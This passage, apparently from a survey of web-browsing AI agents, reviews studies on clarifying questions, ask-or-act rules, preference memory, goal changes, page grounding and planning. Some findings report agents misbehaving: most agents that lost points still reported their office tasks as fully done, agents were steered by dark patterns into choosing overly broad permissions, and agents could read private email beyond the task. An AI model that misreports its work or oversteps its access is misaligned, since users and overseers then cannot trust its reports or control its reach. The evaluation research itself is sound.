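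A defender of the argument can answer that the input from two users is rarely identical, because the context often contains the missing fact. For example, past bookings can show whether a user always or never chooses refundable options. General knowledge can also fill a gap. When Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating a skin disease, DR Tulu covered the severe cases anyway and kept its full score.

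Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *LHAW*. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could already do, then gave the tasks to five models. Results depended heavily on what was missing. In one set of 100 tasks, the models still solved 75% to 92% in at least one of three attempts when the missing piece was background knowledge, such as which group "the team" refers to, but only 31% to 37% when it was a constraint, such as a budget or a cut-off. Letting the agents question a simulated user raised the constraint figures by 29 to 45 percentage points, which suggests that the missing limits were mostly not available anywhere else.

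So the defender is right about some kinds of information, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from those percentages. All the background-knowledge scores are multiples of one twelfth, so that group was probably very small. It is also generous to count a browsing agent as successful if one of three attempts works, because a shop will fulfil the first order it receives even if that order is wrong.

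In another set, from a simulated software company, Pu and colleagues produced 233 incomplete requests. Agents always failed on 146 of them, had mixed results on 54 and reliably worked out the missing detail in 15. The other 18 had become different but complete tasks. The team favoured details that were important and hard to guess, so agents can probably recover more of what ordinary requests leave out.

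A browsing agent in a logged-in account often has more information than these test agents did, including old orders, saved addresses and perhaps email. Some of it will be out of date, as the old filter order may be. The agent can also breach a limit the user never mentioned while searching for the answer, for instance by reading private email to find the conference dates.

Premise 3 has the weakest support. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that language models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when asked the question itself. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification. At least in question answering, models often fail to ask for reasons other than an inability to recognise ambiguity.

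Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested something closer to what a browsing agent does. They built 263 pairs of tasks in sandboxes. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, means it should ask or decline. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. It scored 69.4% on pairs with a missing detail, and no model scored above 53.3% on pairs where the action was ambiguous.

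Within each model, success on the first half of a pair, which tested skill at the task, had almost no correlation with success on the second, which tested restraint (−0.10 on average, where 0 means no relation). Newer Claude models correctly held back more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at holding back. This difference between families suggests that restraint depends on what a developer trains for. All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

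The results from Huang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Of the five models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on complete requests, about 84%, but came fourth on incomplete ones, with 17%. Unanswered questions don't explain the drop in rank, because the ranking stays the same in the estimates that assume full answers.

Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness. Huang and colleagues ran the same models in four harnesses. With incomplete requests, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect the difference comes from whether the harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, a company could switch to a much stronger model and still have an agent that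 rarely asks.

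## How agents fill gaps: asking, inferring and following changed goals

When a request leaves out a detail, an agent can ask the user or act on its best guess, which the user's past orders or browsing history may improve. Answering a question about every detail could take the user as much effort as doing the task by hand, so the agent needs a way to decide which gaps are worth asking about.

### When a question is worth its cost

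A simple rule compares the expected loss from guessing with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's reading of the request is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking, including the user's time and any delay. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

In the fridge-filter example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the household still has the fridge it had in March. If the filter doesn't fit, returning it costs the user $15 in postage and time, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $15 = $3. If answering a question costs the user the equivalent of $1, the agent should ask. If the shop collects wrong parts for free and a wrong order costs the user only $0.50, the expected loss is $0.10 and the agent should order without asking.

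Under the same rule, an agent needs a confidence of at least 1 − *c*/*L* to go ahead without asking. That is about 93% for the $15 return and 99.75% for a nonrefundable $400 flight. When *L* is smaller than *c*, the agent should never ask, however unsure it is.

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it for a question *a*, given the conversation so far, *h*, as

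*V*(*a* | *h*) = E*ₒ* [ max*ᵧ* E[ *U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o* ] ] − max*ᵧ* E[ *U*(*y*) | *h* ]

Here *o* is the user's answer, *y* is the result the agent produces, and *U*(*y*) is its value to the user. The first term is the highest value the agent can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the highest value it can expect without asking. If the answer always shows which reading is right, the difference is (1 − *p*) × *L*, and the agent should ask when this exceeds *c*.

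The formula also explains why an answer can be informative and still useless. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user without helping the agent choose, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

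The rule's main weakness is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself. If it estimates 95% when the true chance is 80%, it calculates an expected loss of 75 cents and doesn't ask, but the user's actual expected loss is $3. An agent that never considers a second reading in effect sets *p* to 1, so no potential loss is large enough to make it ask. Wen and colleagues found that this was what usually happened on ResearchQA.

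*L* is also an estimate, and the harm from sending a message to the wrong person is harder to quantify than a return fee. The size of the possible loss seems to have had little influence on the agents that Ji and colleagues tested.

If the agent would still be wrong with probability *e* after hearing the answer, the benefit of asking falls to (1 − *p* − *e*) × *L*. When *e* is 0.15, the question about the fridge is worth 75 cents, and the agent should no longer ask it.

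Finally, the rule treats the decision as a single choice made at one moment. An agent can often check an old order first, which takes almost no effort from the user. It can also wait until there are options to look at, when users like those in the study by Guo and colleagues may know better what they want. But if the user has gone to bed by then, the fare may rise before they answer. Each further question is also probably more of a burden than the last, because people lose patience.

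The questions discussed here are about what the user wants. Asking permission for an action the agent has already chosen is a separate matter.

### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026, the payments company Visa published a test of how well agents find out what a shopper needs. The company gave 22 models from 12 developers 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal-care appliance (Visa, 2026). The shopper was also an AI agent, which had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). In one scenario, the shopper wants a new TV and mentions a relative's favourite brand and a membership with a supplier. The agent being tested has to find out the budget, the video formats the TV must support and what the shopper needs for gaming.

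To pass, an agent had to uncover every need on the list and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable. Each model tried each scenario three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in all. Across all models, 57.2% of runs passed. The best two models, versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, each passed 82.2% of their runs (37 of 45), and the worst passed 28.9% (13 of 45).

The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. This is partly true by definition, since an agent couldn't pass without uncovering the needs. The consistency results are more informative. Models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. If each model always passed or always failed a given scenario, that figure would equal the overall pass rate of 57.2%. If every run independently had the same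 chance of success, it would be about 19%. The actual figure is between the two, so a user whose agent found the right TV once has some reason, but not a strong one, to expect it to do so again.

In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the agent still bought something. Not all of these were bad purchases, because an agent also failed if it guessed the shopper's needs correctly without asking. For example, it would get no credit for inferring a budget from old orders. Visa's test therefore measures how thoroughly an agent questions a shopper more than how well it would serve a shopper who wants to save time.

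The ranking of individual models is also uncertain. According to Roberts, a Claude agent came third with 76%, which is only about three runs behind the leaders. A week after the original release, Visa's announcement in Taiwan gave a slightly lower overall pass rate of 56.6%, with the same best and worst scores. 蘇 (2026) reports these figures in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* without explaining the change.

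Unlike the simulated shopper, a real one may tire of the questions or not know which video formats matter. Visa also left checkout and payment for later tests, so the runs ended without an order. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of products meant to make shopping by agents more trustworthy. It has published replays of the runs and a white paper on the Visa Payments Frontier site, where people can also try the test.

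Another company's test supports the same conclusion. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), built for the shopping platform Shopee, has 662 tasks based on real Amazon products and reviews. Some requirements were in the request, some were in a customer profile that the agent had to look up, and some were in answers that it got only by asking the right question. The best of seven models chose the right product in 57.1% of tasks, and models met the hidden requirements less often than the visible ones.

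### Training a model to ask

A developer who wants an agent to ask good questions could reward it whenever a question leads to a successful task. But the agent might have succeeded without the question, and would then learn to ask for no reason. Huang, Zhang and colleagues get around this by comparing runs that start from the same point:

1. The training program picks a point in a conversation where the agent could ask something. A simulated user has a fixed goal that the agent can't see.
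2. The program usually finishes the task five times from there. In two runs the agent carries on as it likes. The other three begin with a question about a missing detail, such as a travel date or a budget, with two runs for the detail that looks most promising and one for another.
3. For each question, the program subtracts the average result of carrying on from the average result of asking. The difference is what the question added.
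4. A small extra network, the controller, learns to predict this difference from the conversation. The same results train the agent to choose questions and to act on the answers.

After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted gain and asks it if that gain is above zero. Training already subtracts any penalty for asking from the results, so this is the ask-or-act rule with *c* moved to the other side. The agent doesn't need separate values for *p* and *L*, but the controller can still mispredict the gain on requests unlike those it was trained on. Where a benchmark set no penalty for questions, the team used zero, which favors agents that ask a lot.

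The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on IN3, a set of instructions of which some are vague and others complete. The trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.74% before training. Training improved this skill more than using a larger model did, since the untrained Qwen3-14B, which is more than three times as large, reached 70.06%.

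An agent that decides to ask may still not get all the details it needs. On the vague instructions, the trained agent recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, a set of questions with information removed, it resolved every missing point in only 34.87% of tasks.

The agent then has to use what the user tells it. In one travel task, the simulated user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed, while the trained model found an itinerary with a single airline.

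Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried steering training towards the most informative questions instead of those with the most predicted benefit. On airline and telecom service tasks, this did slightly worse than no steering, possibly because the questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

M R and colleagues start from the opposite end, with complete requests from which they remove details. They worked with image generation because very detailed descriptions of images already exist. A language model splits each description into separate details, each with a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check, such as whether the car is red. The program hides some of them, favouring the important ones, and rewrites the rest as a natural request. The assistant can then question a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks, and who may run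 out of patience. Its reward is the share of the hidden details that appear in its final description:

*u* = (sum of the weights of recovered details) / (sum of the weights of hidden details)

The limited patience corresponds to *c* here, since asking about the table's wood may use up the chance to ask about something more important.

The team trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. People matched a reference image more closely with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. Tests with people provide better evidence than tests with simulated users. But a person who gets the wrong image can ask for another, so the study doesn't show how such an assistant would behave when a wrong guess leads to an order. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used only simulated users, and neither team tested its method on live websites.

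### Inferring a preference from browsing history

An agent doesn't need to ask a question it can answer itself, and a browser holds a long record of what its user has looked at. In *PERSONATRAIL*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) test how well agents use such a record. They invented 100 users, each with an age, an occupation and hobbies, and had an agent browse live websites as each of them. To give a user a taste for one genre of book, for example, the agent visited a library site five to eight times and picked a different title in that genre each time. The benchmark has 2,524 requests across 317 websites.

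Some requests depend on the user's habits, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". Others refer to a single occasion, such as the recipe the user looked at last Tuesday. An agent needs a different kind of memory for each. It can't find Tuesday's recipe from a general note that the user likes Italian food, and a list of every page visited doesn't directly show which genre the user prefers.

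Earlier memory systems for web agents did poorly on both kinds because they mainly stored how to do things on a site and dropped the details of what the user had chosen. Yang and colleagues' system, PACMEM, keeps two stores. It splits the history into single-purpose episodes and saves each in the first store with its date, page addresses and actions. It then groups similar episodes, and a language model writes a sentence or two for the second store about what each group has in common, such as a favourite shop. PACMEM looks up the closest entries to a new request in both stores, and a language model picks the useful ones. It outperformed the earlier systems on both kinds of request.

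The pattern requests favour inference, though. Each invented user keeps to one taste throughout the relevant visits, and the request is written so that following it is correct, so an agent never loses points for applying the past pattern. Real users often shop for someone else or for an unusual occasion. Suppose nine of the last ten books a user bought were crime novels, and the user now writes, "Order a paperback for my niece's birthday." An agent that takes *p* from the history puts the chance that a crime novel is right at 90%. If a bad present means a loss of $8, the expected loss is 80 cents, and with *c* at $1 the agent orders without asking. But the history reflects the user's own reading, and if the chance that the niece wants a crime novel is really 30%, the expected loss is $5.60, which is more than *c*, so the agent should have asked.

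A long history of a user's activity can make an agent more confident without making it more accurate. The agent first has to judge whether the current task resembles earlier ones, and the request may contain only a small clue, such as the word "niece", which suggests that the purchase is for someone else. On a shared account there may be no clue at all, because the agent can't tell one person's purchases from another's. The phrase "I usually enjoy" tells the agent to use the history, but many requests contain nothing like it.

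### When the user changes the goal

A correct reading of a request can become outdated while the agent is working. Suppose the user who asked for a hotel in Lyon under €150 sends another message during the search. "It should be within walking distance of the venue" adds a requirement and keeps the price limit. "Actually, up to €200 is fine" replaces the limit. "If nothing nearby is under €150, go up to €200" raises the limit conditionally, so the agent has to check the results before applying the new one.

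In *DYNAREV*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned tasks from two existing web benchmarks into 181 tasks with changes of these three kinds. They sent each change when the agent reached a certain stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results. If they had sent it after a fixed share of the steps, different agents would have received the same change at very different points in their work. Each agent could take up to 100 steps, and a judge model checked every requirement against the final answer and the pages the agent had seen.

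| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Requirements met, on average | Suitable response within three actions of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.5% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 28.2% | 59.8% | 68.8% |

These scores partly reflect how hard the tasks are, since many would be difficult even if the goal didn't change. In a comparison on 30 tasks where the changes only added requirements, giving agents every requirement at the start raised the score in 28% of cases, lowered it in 32% and made no difference in the rest. Agents given the requirements one at a time didn't do consistently worse, but they usually took more steps.

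The evidence is mixed on whether an override, which requires the agent to drop something as well as add something, is harder than an addition. On the shorter tasks, which mostly involve finding something on a website, all five models met fewer requirements with overrides than with additions. Claude's average, for example, was 69.7% with overrides and 85.8% with additions. On the longer research tasks, all five did better with overrides. The two kinds of change came in different sets of tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain both results.

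Agents that responded to a change at once didn't always respect it at the end. DeepSeek met 68.3% of the changed requirements when it responded suitably to the change and 64.4% when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that adjusted correctly to a change but later broke the new requirement. Another worked out that the condition for accepting a cheaper option had been met, but still chose the more expensive one, as if the old rule applied. The team didn't count how often agents kept to an outdated requirement, so it's unclear how common this is.

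The harness may be partly responsible. It gave the agent all the user's messages in order, so old limits stayed in the input alongside their replacements, and the agent had to work out at every step which applied. On a subset of tasks, the team had DeepSeek continue from a single rewritten instruction that stated the current goal. The average score rose from 64.7% to 71.8%, and the agent needed about 45 steps instead of 50. Deleting the record of earlier steps barely changed the score. Restarting the browser lowered it to 58.6%, because the agent had to repeat work and sometimes ran out of steps. The team tested only one model, but the change to the instructions is easy to make, and it makes sense for a harness to keep one up-to-date statement of the goal.

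However, rewriting the instruction doesn't undo what the agent has already done on the website. If the user decides on a two-pack after the agent has put a single filter in the basket, the agent may add the two-pack and buy both, even if the new goal is stated perfectly. A search filter set under the old instruction can also keep hiding hotels that the new instruction allows. The agent has to look for earlier changes that no longer fit the goal and undo them.

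DynaRev also ensures that a change never arrives too late. If an agent tries to finish while a change is still waiting, the harness stops it and delivers the message. In real use, a user who thinks of the two-pack a minute after the agent has pressed "Place order" depends on the shop accepting cancellations.

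## Reading a page and picking the right element

The product page in the fridge example offered a six-monthly subscription at $31 and a single filter at $33. To buy one filter, the agent had to match each price to its option and select the right one. How reliably a model does this depends partly on how the harness presents the page.

### Four ways to show a page to a model

Most harnesses use one of these forms, or a mix of them:

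- Page source: the HTML from which the browser built the page.
- Accessibility tree: the browser's simplified list of elements, with their roles and labels.
- Screenshot: a picture of the part of the page that is on screen.
- Screenshot with numbered boxes: the same picture, with a numbered box around each element the agent can use. Researchers call this a "set of marks".

Here is an invented fragment of the filter page as page source, with the two options and a basket button:

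```
<div class="option selected">
  <input type="radio" id="a" name="plan" checked>
  <label for="a">Every 6 months</label>
  <span class="price">$31</span>
</div>
<div class="option">
  <input type="radio" id="b" name="plan">
  <label for="b">One-time purchase</label>
  <span class="price">$33</span>
</div>
<button class="icon-basket"></button>
```

In an accessibility tree, with reference numbers from the harness, the same fragment looks roughly like this:

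```
[14] radio "Every 6 months", checked
     text "$31"
[15] radio "One-time purchase"
     text "$33"
[16] button
```

The page source doesn't directly show how the page looks, such as whether a pop-up is covering the button. The tree leaves out the two containers that tied each price to its option, so the model has to infer from the order that $31 is the subscription price. The tree also doesn't show what the button does, because the site's programmer gave it a basket icon but no text label. The only remaining clue is the name "icon-basket" in the page source.

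A screenshot shows the basket and the layout, but the model has to read the text from pixels and sees only what fits on the screen. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of a set of 60 everyday computer tasks with a normal screen and 28% with the screen magnified to 150%.

Numbered boxes let the model refer precisely to elements in a screenshot, but they can cover text or each other. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025), the agent gets both a numbered screenshot and an accessibility tree, and its instructions warn that the labels sometimes overlap.

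Combining forms of a page fills some of these gaps, but the agent reads more and costs more to run. Kim and colleagues gave one agent both accessibility trees and cleaned text, which is page text without most of the markup and often without the buttons and input fields. On website tasks, it took in about 74,000 tokens per call, compared with about 10,000 for agents that used trees alone, and cost about twice as much. The agent did some of this extra reading to check one version of a page against the other.

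### Element numbers and screen coordinates

After choosing an action, the model has to tie it to one element or position on the screen, a step engineers call grounding.

When the model picks an element by number, the click lands on that element, so the typical error is choosing the wrong one. A results page may have 20 buttons labelled "Add to basket", and the model has to work out which one goes with the right product. Numbers can also go out of date when the page changes, though Vardanyan considers them stable enough for short sequences of actions. An element missing from the tree has no number.

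With screen coordinates, the model gives a position, such as 210 pixels across and 237 down, and the harness clicks there. This works on anything visible, including a spreadsheet that the site draws as a picture. The typical error is a click on the button next to the intended one. Accurate coordinates can also fail if an advert loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down. In both methods, the mistaken click is usually a valid one, so the browser reports no error.

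Some evidence suggests that agents using coordinates cope better when a page looks unusual. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on pages with everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and delays. When the disturbance was visual, the performance of agents that used coordinates dropped relatively little, while that of several agents that used element numbers dropped more. The agents also differed in many other ways, and Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory.

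### Office work from screenshots alone

The newest models make few errors with coordinates. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 8, 2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder. It works from screenshots and acts through clicks and keystrokes, without an accessibility tree or direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns. A fixed program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

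GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, all at their maximum reasoning settings. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for most of the points these four models lost. On the remaining 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, but found no fair way to separate the top models by their use of the browser.

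In each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. Five of the models, including the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. In an illustrative task from the study, the agent has to fill in the total for June in a small table where the entries are 130, 52 and 18. If it reads 52 as 62, it will click the right cell, type 210 instead of 200 and save the file.

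Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models tools to run code and view images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, probably because a program can read a cell's value exactly. The code runs were also much cheaper:

| Model | Cost per attempt, browser | Cost per attempt, code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

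On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, using code cost about 80% less than using the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

The agents' reports usually did not reveal these errors. In 349 of the 400 attempts (87%) where the agent finished but lost points, it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Trying again would often not have helped. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

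These results look very different from those in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a March study that tested small models and identified low-level execution as the main bottleneck. Stronger models probably explain much of the difference, but the two studies also classify errors differently. In the March study, execution covers every choice of action based on the current page, so an agent that misreads a price and selects the wrong option has made an execution error. Artificial Analysis would probably count that as a reading error. The newest models may therefore still have part of the execution problem found in the March study, even though they click accurately.

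The 98% is also an average of partial scores, so it doesn't mean that 98% of the files were perfect. And the tasks took place in familiar software whose makers have no reason to mislead users.

### Old and new designs of the same site

Websites change their layout, and an agent that can use today's version may fail on the next one. Ishmam and Marino tested this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different eras of the web. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same across designs. The table shows the success rates of two small open models on the designs where each did worst and best.

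| What the model received | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Page source | 20.4% to 27.8% | 12.6% to 19.7% |
| Accessibility tree | 19.4% to 27.5% | 15.2% to 21.7% |
| Plain screenshot | 0.3% to 1.3% | 8.1% to 10.7% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 2.6% to 21.4% | 7.4% to 14.8% |

People completed 97.1% of the tasks. With numbered boxes, Qwen did worst on the oldest design. Some older pages put the search box at the bottom or had long articles with no table of contents, but the underlying code was often simpler than on modern pages. This probably explains why Qwen's results varied less when it received text.

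Training on a single website design made agents more fragile. After training on the oldest design, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 23.0% of tasks on that design but only 9.7% on a typical modern one, down from 18.8% before training. When Ishmam and Marino trained it on five designs, it completed 29.7% of tasks on the unseen sixth.

These results don't show that agents should always use text, because only about a quarter of the goals needed or benefited from visual information, and the plain-screenshot scores are far below the leading models' scores in the office study. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of those models on old and new designs.

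Wu and colleagues tested seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent did the same tasks on clean pages and on disturbed ones, with three attempts at each. All seven completed fewer tasks on the disturbed pages. The best agent succeeded at least once on 85.6% of tasks on clean pages and 71.4% on disturbed ones.

Changes in appearance reduced success the least, by 16% in relative terms. Confusing or contradictory content reduced it by 27%, and timing problems, such as delays and interruptions, by 35%. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs but only 78.6% of disturbed ones. Each run was limited to ten steps, which left the agents little room to recover, so completion might fall less in longer runs.

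### Missing and misleading labels

An agent that works from the accessibility tree depends on labels that programmers write for screen readers but sometimes omit. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) measured more than 17 million elements in two collections of interface screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Labels covered 17.74% of the elements in the 2017 collection and 57.27% in the 2024 one, but the collections contain different apps, so the difference doesn't show that labelling improved. In both, input controls, which an agent needs to fill in forms, had the worst coverage. Elements that people touched in recorded demonstrations had better labels than comparable ones on the same screens, so a benchmark built from such recordings may be easier than ordinary use.

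A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a programmer copies the code for a "Delete" button and changes the visible text to "Save for later" but forgets to change the hidden label. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree will still identify it as a "Delete" button. The reverse mistake could make the agent delete something it meant to keep.

Hidden text can influence agents. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) ran 300 trials on a copy of a news site with models from that time. The agents ignored advertisements whose message was purely visual, and clicked banners only when they had a proper button or an off-screen text label that a person wouldn't see.

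An agent is unlikely to notice a bad label while doing another task. *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?* (2026) tested agents built on Browser Use that were assigned specifically to find such faults. They found some when the instructions named the element and the kind of check, but couldn't reliably produce a complete and accurate list.

Site owners can help agents by making their sites easier to read and use. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compared an ordinary site with a version designed this way, on five tasks with three models. The pass rate rose from 23.3% to 100% on one task and from 16.7% to 93.3% on another. On a task with several constraints, it rose only from 60.0% to 76.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

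### Designs that steer the visitor

Even an easily read page can lead the agent to the wrong choice if it uses a dark pattern, a design that tricks visitors into something that benefits the site's owner. For example, a shop might silently add a warranty to the basket. Unlike an injected instruction, which is text posing as a command from the user, a dark pattern presents the agent with only ordinary buttons, prices and defaults.

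In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built TrickyArena, a test environment with a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. They could switch 14 dark patterns on and off. In the main test, six agents running GPT-4o each faced 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern, three times each. The agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern.

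The agents that were best at the tasks were also the most susceptible to deceptive patterns. Some of the weaker agents avoided one only because they got stuck before reaching it. Browser Use completed the task but fell for the pattern in 46.2% of runs, and completed it while avoiding the pattern in 13.6%. Warnings in the prompt helped only partly, and even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

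Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on nine online marketplaces, each built in two versions with the same products and prices. Exactly one product best met each request, but one version used eight common sales techniques to favour other products. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the neutral version and 17.3% on the one with sales techniques. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

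Li and colleagues then tested the techniques one at a time with Sol on 20 shopping tasks:

| Technique in use | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Search ranking that favours certain products | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing, which reveals part of the cost late | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
| All eight together | 51.7% |

Placement affected which products agents bought as well as which they found. In a further test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

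Drip pricing exploits reading errors more directly by showing the price of a basic version in the search results and the price of the version the user asked for only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, always the one with the misleading first price. In other failed runs, agents found the best product but rejected it after misreading or forgetting a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price.

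More reasoning helps when there are few options. At a high reasoning setting, Sol bought the best product in 90.0% of runs on the 20 shopping tasks, even with all eight techniques in use. But with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, it scored 90.0% on the neutral site and 0% on the steering site, because it stopped at the first page in all 50 runs. A harness that made the agent settle the user's criteria before browsing and check its decision before buying raised the steering-site score to 80.0%.

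Steering can also affect an agent's choices in ways that the final result doesn't show. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a permission, such as access to photos. The agents could choose a narrow permission that was enough for the task or a broad one that gave more access than the task needed. When the page highlighted and preselected the broad option, GPT-6 Luna completed every task but chose the right permission in only 40% of runs. It chose correctly in 64% of runs with highlighting alone and 46% with preselection alone.

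Wang and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by having the agent list the options as text, which a second call to the same model judges without seeing the screenshot. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and the second call makes the final decision. With this check, the three models they tested chose the right permission in 96% to 100% of runs under the same steering. But if the agent misreads an option when listing it, the second call receives the same error.

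## Plans: made in advance, step by step, or by search

A plan is a sequence of steps that an agent expects to lead from the current page to the user's goal. The steps can be single clicks or larger subgoals such as "find the right filter" and "check that it arrives by Friday". In the fridge example, the agent could write out the whole sequence before opening the shop, decide on each click when it reaches the relevant page, or try several routes and keep the best. The main difficulty is that an agent planning ahead has to guess what later pages contain.

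### Three planning strategies

The simplest agents choose one action at a time. Engineers often call this the ReAct style, after a 2022 method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in words and acting:

```
repeat until finished or out of steps:
    observe the page
    reason about the goal, the history and the page
    choose one action and run it
```

The agent makes every decision with the current page in its input, so it can respond at once if the filter is sold out. But it doesn't look ahead, so it may add a cheap filter to the basket and type in the address before it reaches the page showing that the shop can't deliver until Monday.

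An agent can instead write the whole plan first:

```
observe the first page
write a plan: step 1, step 2, ..., step n
for each step:
    run it
    if the page doesn't match the plan:
        stop, or write a new plan
```

A written plan makes an agent less likely to lose track of its goal, but some of the planned steps may turn out to be impossible. *WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with a search on Amazon for a highly rated book from 2024. An agent with a full plan intends to use a "Publication Year" filter, which the page doesn't have. A step-by-step agent gets distracted by the best-rated book on the current page and never filters the whole catalogue by rating.

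The third strategy, tree search, keeps a record of alternatives. Each page the agent reaches is a point in a tree, and each action is a branch:

```
put the starting page on the list of open pages
repeat until a page meets the goal or the budget runs out:
    pick the open page with the highest score
    propose several actions for it
    for each action:
        return the browser to that page
        run the action
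        score the resulting page and add it to the list
```

The scores come from a value function, *V*, which gives each page *s* a number from 0 to 1 for how close it seems to the goal. A page that meets the goal gets 1. The agent continues from

*s*ₙₑₓₜ = argmax *V*(*s*), taken over all open pages *s*

Suppose the product page for the R-7 filter scores 0.7 and a page of other search results scores 0.5. The agent explores the product page first. If every page it reaches from there shows delivery on Monday and scores 0.2, the agent goes back to the search results, which now have the highest remaining score. Shahnovsky and Dror use a 2024 system by Koh and colleagues as their example. In that system, the model reasons about the same page several separate times, and the score combines the results.

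Bad scores make the search slow as well as inaccurate. With three candidate actions per page, there are 3⁵ = 243 five-step routes, and the agent can try only a few of them.

### Comparison with classical search

Shahnovsky and Dror match each of these strategies to a standard search algorithm. They pair step-by-step agents with breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away before anything two steps away. Agents that plan in advance are paired with depth-first search, which follows one route to its end, then backs up to the last junction and tries another. Tree-search agents are paired with best-first search, which always continues from the most promising place found so far.

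Shahnovsky and Dror compare the tree-search agent to best-first search and the step-by-step agent to breadth-first search. The first comparison is accurate, but the second doesn't really fit. They make the second comparison because the model considers the possible next actions before choosing one. A breadth-first search, however, would visit the page behind each of those actions. The agent visits one page and keeps no list of the others, so it is closer to a greedy search, which takes whichever option looks best at each step.

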